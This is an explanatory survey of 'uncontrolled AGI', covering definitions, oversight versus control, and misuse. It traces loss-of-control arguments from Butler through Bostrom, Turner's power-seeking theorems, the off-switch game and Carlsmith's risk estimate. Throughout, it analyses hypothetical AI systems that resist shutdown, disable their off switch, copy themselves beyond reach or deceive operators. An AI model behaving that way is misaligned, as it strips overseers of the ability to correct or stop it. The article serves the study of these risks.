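# Uncontrolled artificial general intelligence: definitions, the loss-of-control scenario, and how it differs from misuse

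## What "uncontrolled AGI" means

Uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level abilities that operates without effective human oversight or control and holds power over systems people depend on, such as electricity, water, communications and supply chains. It is a feared possibility, and nobody has yet reported a system that fits the full description. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish it from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system that follows orders to cause harm.

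### What counts as AGI

An AGI is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter set a higher and more commercial standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

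The best-known attempt to put these meanings in order is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates a system on its performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (how many kinds of task it can do that well). The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. The ability to learn new skills counts, but physical tasks do not. The rating depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

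| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
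| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be "artificial superintelligence") |

The examples are dated, but the thresholds still help explain why people misunderstand one another when they discuss AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs. Morris and colleagues place that usage at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Generality may also need more gradations than just narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide it into its own levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

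Definitions of AGI also differ in which people the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with both at zero for storing long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues would test ten faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The research organisation METR, in its primer *AGI*, requires much more than either. Its AGI would automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. A machine could beat the median adult on all ten of Burnell's faculties and still fall well short of METR's definition.

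The dispute reached the public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The verdict can therefore depend on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of "the system". ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, declined to call the result AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial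 things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

### Agents, oversight and control

An AGI could in principle do nothing but answer questions. An AI agent takes actions over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a computer or a network connection. The people who build and deploy an agent largely decide how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an example agent at five levels of autonomy, where the user's role changes but the model, tools and request stay the same. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", since a developer might build one and choose not to let it act alone. Even "AI as an Agent", the highest level on their own autonomy scale, assumes a system that behaves as people intend without constant supervision and consults them when appropriate.

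Some definitions blur the distinction between capability and control by making autonomy part of AGI itself. OpenAI's charter does this, and so does *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers that suggests reading the letters as "autonomous general intelligence" and describes a system that works completely unsupervised. On that reading, an AGI is unsupervised by definition, which makes it hard to ask whether people could supervise an equally capable system.

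Oversight is people's ability to see and judge what a system is doing, and control is their ability to direct, correct, constrain or stop it. Engineers who can read a full log of an agent's actions but cannot reach the servers running its copies have oversight without control. An operator who has an off switch but does not know what the machine is doing has crude control and cannot tell when to use it.

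The literature does not consistently distinguish control from oversight. METR, for instance, describes loss of control as AI systems operating beyond human *oversight*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that even long discussions of the subject rarely establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which shifts attention from the machine to what people want from the world. It adds that control always belongs to somebody, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it.

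Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but an unaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. Control here means control by the developer, so a system that serves its developer faithfully may still be beyond everyone else's control.

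Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that no person intended, whether it comes from misalignment, an ordinary fault or careless deployment. If an AI agent stops a city's water pumps because an extortionist told it to, that is misuse. If it stops them because the utility told it to cut the electricity bill, that is an accident. Researchers add a third category, structural harm, which grows out of competition, incentives or dependence and has no single culprit.

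Misuse can turn into loss of control. For example, an AI agent used to extort a city might copy itself to machines that the extortionist cannot reach and carry on after the city has paid. Nobody would then control it. For any incident, it therefore helps to ask separately who or what caused the harm, how much control people lost, and whether they can get it back.

### Three parts that can occur separately

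An uncontrolled AGI is a general and capable system that operates without effective oversight or control and has a hold over infrastructure, utilities or supply chains. None of these features implies the others, as a few imagined cases show.

An AGI can be highly capable and still be under control. For example, a laboratory could keep one on an isolated computer, where staff read every answer and approve every action, and not use it to run anything the public needs.

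A worm, a small program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can spread through a single software flaw until its author cannot recall it and nobody else can clear it from every machine. The worm is then out of control, but it has no general ability, and if the computers it infects do nothing important, it has no power over anyone's life.

On an electricity grid, software matches generation to demand every few seconds, faster than any engineer could, and a whole region depends on it. But engineers monitor the software, can correct it, and can take over by hand.

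The definition requires all three parts together, which are general ability, control over something vital, and people's inability to control the system. The AI Frontiers essay describes a hypothetical AGI that opens cryptocurrency wallets and rents servers to run copies of itself. Such a system would be general, uncontrolled and a serious worry, but hospitals and ports would keep running if it vanished. An AGI that schedules a country's freight while dispatchers can override it has general ability and runs something vital, but people still control it. Badly designed pump software that staff cannot halt in time is out of control and runs something vital, but it is nothing like an AGI.

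People worry about the combination because the parts affect one another. A more capable system has more ways to evade the people who watch it. A system that runs the water supply is hard to shut down even with a working off switch, because doing so may also cut off the water.

An AGI can be uncontrolled without being hostile or having the other unnecessary features that films have attached to the idea. Uuk and colleagues allow that people can lose control of a system that is unpredictable but seeks no power. They also describe a passive route, in which people hand over decisions until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty system wrecks the food supply chain, for example, people have lost control of something they care about, even if the system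 isn't ruling anything.

Consciousness is not required either. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine with no inner experience can qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, makes the same point.

An AGI need only match people; it doesn't have to be superhuman. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats level of intelligence and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Chin and colleagues think that AI behaviour far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control. Morris and colleagues expect most concerns about extreme risk to emerge at their two highest levels, where a system might deceive operators whom it broadly outperforms. These positions are compatible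 if they concern different kinds of loss of control. A weak system can do damage that people fail to prevent, but resisting determined efforts to remove it probably takes much more ability.

### The phrase in use, and the charge that AGI is empty

"Uncontrolled AGI" is one of several informal terms that writers use almost interchangeably. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on crisis exercises at the research institute RAND, refers to "rogue AI agents" behind a global cyberattack. The AI Frontiers essay uses "uncontained" in its title and "rogue AGI" in its text, and warns that AGI would become "widely available, uncontrolled, and, soon after that, uncontrollable". A system is uncontrolled if nobody is controlling it, and uncontrollable if nobody could.

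Official texts use the term "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among four systemic risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the term covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the distinction between those two outcomes, and notes that even cases where control cannot be regained would vary in severity and would not all end in extinction. "Uncontrolled AGI" is best understood as an everyday name for the severe end of this range, where the system's hold over vital services makes control harder to regain.

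Some scholars think the "AGI" in "uncontrolled AGI" refers to nothing definite. Mueller's article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI in its subtitle an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. It argues that more evidence about capabilities is unlikely ever to settle the matter, because rival parties exploit the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to think of AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI an "irrelevant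 marketing term".

Even if the charge is right, a policy for "uncontrolled AGI" can still have a subject, because definitions of loss of control mostly don't rely on the term "AGI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to general-purpose AI systems. Uuk and colleagues ask whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system, and Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still set and achieve their goals. One can ask either question about a system without first deciding whether it is an AGI. METR frames its list of dangers around AGI but accepts that systems short of AGI could pose them to a lesser degree.

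This reply seems sound, but it defends only the idea that there is a danger, not every claim people make about it. The critics are right that anyone who says control will fail *when AGI arrives* needs to explain which AGI they mean. The new vocabulary is still vague, since "general-purpose" is also a matter of degree. And if Chin and colleagues are right, most people who write about losing control have yet to explain what control is.

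## The argument that a capable machine could escape control, 1872 to 2022

People worried about losing control of machines long before anyone spoke of AGI. Early writers mostly guessed at what would happen once machines became clever enough. From 2008 onwards, philosophers and computer scientists turned these guesses into an argument whose steps readers can check separately, and proved some of those steps as theorems about idealised agents.

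### Early statements, from Butler to Vinge

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its advanced machines after a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than living things and would one day rule humans. Butler had tried out the idea in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The scholar also claims that people who lost every machine at once, along with the knowledge of how to build more, would be extinct in six weeks. Butler had thus already seen that people may be unable to switch off a machine because they depend on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that the machines in the novel never take control.

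Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a talk of about 1951. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". *Irony with a Point*, an article on Turing's writing about intelligent machines, places the remark in a passage about intellectuals who fear for their jobs, so Turing may have been partly teasing them. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought people would feel humbled even if that worked. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how hard it would be to turn off the power.

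Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, shifted attention from the machine's power to its purpose. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that a machine may work too fast for people to interfere once they have started it. He concluded that its makers should be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough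 to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would need its cooperation before they could ensure it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, built on Good in a 1993 essay about the "singularity", a point beyond which technological change becomes too fast to follow. He thought humanity might go extinct if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at the edge of the "visionary fringe", and Burden and colleagues find that scepticism reasonable because none of these writers had a formal theory or observations to support such large claims.

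### Why different goals could favour the same behaviour

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine might resist control even if no one built it to, because a system that pursues a goal will tend to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources. Almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the system stops running, runs out of resources or starts pursuing something else. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore favor staying in operation and gathering resources, unless the goal itself counts against them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a phrase that many later papers repeat.

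The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence and made it widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as people pursue money. It is convergent if reaching it makes success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The argument depends on this thesis, because otherwise one could reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that taking over is wrong.

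Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it has an incentive to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference means fewer paperclips. A more modest target doesn't obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting them again.

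Russell explained how a machine might get a dangerous goal that nobody wanted. People cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the machine a simpler goal as a substitute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person because this is the fastest way to run the trials. Simple systems have done similar things on a tiny scale. An agent trained to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests.

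Thorstad mainly objects that the usual statement of instrumental convergence conflates claims of very different strength. Power may well be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue power may also want only a little. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, informal and formal, fail to establish a claim that strong.

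### The theorem on power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. They model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, from nothing at 0 to almost as much as immediate ones near 1.

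Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, one takes many different reward functions, works out how much an optimal agent could collect from *s* under each, and averages the results:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

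The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose state A offers every option that state B does, under different labels, and more. Swapping the labels turns each reward function that makes B better into one that makes A better. Therefore, among all the permutations of a reward function, at least as many make A better as make B better.

A small example shows how this applies to shutdown. An agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off". There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. "Off" gets the highest reward in six, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reward permutations in their example world, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a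 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the figure to three-quarters. Shutdown is optimal less often when the agent has more states to settle in. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately optimal.

The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that the world has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and that shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. "Most" means most permutations, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking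 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

Thorstad objects to the method of counting states. His example replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If that prediction is fair, adding such a network would be an easy fix for the danger. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

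Thorstad also denies that an agent could easily have had any permutation of its actual values. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't just lucky to prefer this to robbing or blackmailing her, and doesn't become more likely to harm her as one lists more ways of doing so. Upbringing favours some values over others, and training presumably does too. The theorem shows that a reward function has to be fairly special before an optimal agent will accept shutdown in such worlds. But the model doesn't include training, so it doesn't show how strongly training favours some values or how often it finds one of these special reward functions.

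### The off-switch game

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues examined whether a machine could be made to accept shutdown by assigning a value to being shut down, and found problems at every setting. If the value is too low, the machine resists shutdown. If it is too high, the machine behaves badly so that people will shut it down. If the machine is exactly indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless the outcome is one of the best. They called a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive them or interfere with their ability to do so.

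Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, instead made the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot tries to maximise what a human values but doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

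Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a well-informed human, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by leaving its off switch alone and deferring to a rational human, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is worth taking.

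Now suppose the robot is certain the action is worth +10. Acting yields 10, and so does deferring to a human who never makes mistakes, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, deferring yields only 9 on average, and the robot would serve its goal better by disabling the switch.

Between these cases, the robot's confidence determines how much human error it can tolerate. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes, for simplicity, that the human is equally likely to make the wrong choice whether the action is good or bad.

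| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

(In the 60% case, a robot with a human worse than this would switch itself off, since acting still has a negative value.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving kind of error, in which the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

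Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[π′] measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Uncertainty and a discerning human both help, and a strong prior opinion hurts. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

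Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to pick out useful actions, and this problem gets worse as the number of available actions grows. The result also depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information. If there are others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. Later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworked it so that the robot learns the human's preferences. In that version, the robot still has to be uncertain to defer to an imperfectly rational human.

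The assumption that the human knows everything relevant matters more, because a very capable system would probably know things that its operators don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The user's computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is written for either the old system or the new one and works only on that system, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Deleting the files has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system without crashing it, for a payoff of −1.

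If the assistant always asks first, the user should say yes only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. So even an assistant that wants exactly what its rational user wants does best by sometimes acting without giving the user a chance to switch it off. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less often. Shared goals and mutual rationality therefore don't guarantee that a machine will leave the decision to people.

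Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. If an agent's choices satisfy six assumptions, it will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button when it prefers what it expects to get by staying on, and will try to get the button pressed when it prefers the result of shutdown. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the situation to walking a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad suggests that preferences can be conditional in this way, and that some natural replies to Thornley abandon the assumption about interference. The theorem would still hold, but designers could use it to identify which kinds of agent to avoid building.

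### Carlsmith's six premises

The results so far concern incentives and give no probability that anything will go wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out to estimate that probability. Carlsmith considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith distinguishes the danger from that of an ordinary malfunction because a planning system with the wrong objective might work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

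Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all of them concern events by 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
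| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%, though the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

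Because Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten points from each gives under 2%. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled, because companies are visibly building capable agents, would get about 10% from Carlsmith's other four probabilities.

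Critics of this kind of estimate, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describe a "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so the more steps they divide an argument into, the less likely its conclusion appears. They may also underestimate how much they would change their view of the later steps if they learned that the early ones were true. The conclusion can also be true even if a step is false. For example, a company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy.

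Carlsmith discusses all these problems and accepts that the product is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. To check whether the number of steps was distorting the result, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, since Carlsmith had deliberately tried to keep the versions consistent. But putting everything into one step would hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also mentions a bias from mostly discussing the subject with people who are already worried about it, which no arithmetic can remove.

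The estimate is probably most useful for locating disagreements, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can say which number is too high. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise, for example, allows a large chance that training against visible power-seeking will work well enough.

### Do trained systems have goals of their own?

Several prominent researchers think the reasoning behind these numbers is wrong. Turner and colleagues name Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell among those who suspect that the fear of machines escaping control comes from treating machines like people. Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so on this view a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone builds the desire into it.

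Omohundro's argument partly answers this, because it derives self-preservation from the pursuit of a goal rather than from an instinct. But it applies only to systems that pursue goals, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, regards it as an open question whether every sufficiently capable AI must do so. Tarsney expects people to build goal-directed systems anyway, because they are useful. A language model isn't much of an agent by itself, but developers can place it inside software that takes an objective from a user, has the model make a plan, carries out the plan and adjusts it in light of the results. Although the user sets the goal, the system may have instrumental reasons to acquire things the user never mentioned. Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that the second premise is false, mainly because collections of specialised tools might handle most tasks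 without any strategic planning.

The mathematical results usually depend on a stricter assumption than that an agent has goals. They assume it maximises expected utility, meaning that it assigns a value to every outcome and always picks the action with the highest average value. One defence is that inconsistent agents lose out in predictable ways, so optimisation will eliminate them. Tarsney adopts the assumption but doubts this defence. Burden and colleagues observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave this way. A trained system might likewise have a loose collection of tendencies rather than a single objective worth fighting for.

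If trained systems do have goals, there is still disagreement about how bad those goals are likely to be. Thorstad argues that examples like Russell's cancer cure date from when programmers had to write goals as simple formulas. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad thinks modern systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are much less likely to misread an instruction so badly.

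The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from being motivated by it. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making it more intelligent won't make it start trying to win, even if it learns what people mean by "good" and "right". This seems correct, and what a model writes about an imaginary situation is limited evidence of what it would do with real tools. But the reply shows only that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Experiments have to settle whether this happens in systems trained on human language, and the experiments on current models came after most of these arguments.

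Scholars also disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts, even for ideal agents. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, without guaranteeing them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the idea that human override is a disadvantage to almost any goal-directed system, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behaviour.

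Tarsney tries to work out how much of the idea is true. In one sense, an agent gains power if it can bring about every range of outcomes it could before, plus some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals will tend to prefer more power of this kind. But many choices don't involve more or less of it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with all the others will choose the first option, while an agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second. Neither option gives the agent more power than the other, and nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

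The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so most ideal agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. Convergence may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where seizing power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney adds that the exact probability may not matter much for policy, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". Much therefore depends on how much of the physical world a machine could bring under its control, which none of the theorems address.

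## Separating accident, misuse and structural causes, 2016 to 2025

Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith worried about machines that would seek power although nobody wanted them to. But an AI system could do the same damage because somebody ordered it to, because of a bug, or because a whole industry came to rely on it too quickly. From about 2016, researchers tried to sort these causes, partly to match each one to a remedy. Their schemes classify simple cases similarly but differ quite a lot on some of the cases that matter most for uncontrolled AGI.

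### Accident, misuse and structure

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt to separate these causes. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight categories by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently, by changing themselves). A janitor who sabotages the software before release acts on purpose, as does a hacker who, after release, flips one sign in the objective of a cancer-curing system so that it tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. A misheard command is a mistake, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is an environmental cause. A system becomes dangerous independently if it rewrites itself until its built-in rules no longer bind it.

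Yampolskiy thought the film plot in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path. Deliberate malice seemed to him the most dangerous, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of flaw. Such a designer could also build in the feared behaviours on purpose, which answers the common objection that they were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems could go in more than one cell.

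*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set malice aside and concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller definition from the 2016 paper, in which a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". By this definition, a misaligned agent causes accidents because it does something its designer didn't want. The word "unexpected" later caused problems because it seems to exclude harm that the designer foresaw and risked anyway.

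*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt with misuse and sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. Its 26 authors included both Amodei and Yampolskiy, so the people who separated accidents from misuse did not belong to rival camps. Another author, Allan Dafoe, soon argued that the two categories left out structural causes.

By 2019 the division between accident and misuse had become a standard way to talk about AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to identify only the last step in a chain of causes. Their example was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash,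 but engineers had turned the brake off, so better vision software would not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

A technology can also do harm when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Some historians think Europe's railways helped start the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Other historians dispute this, but the example illustrates what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called a structural cause.

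Their test is to ask what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. For misuse, they consider a malicious individual's motives or access, and for accidents, an engineer's competence or caution. If the risk would have stayed about the same no matter who behaved better, the cause is structural. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

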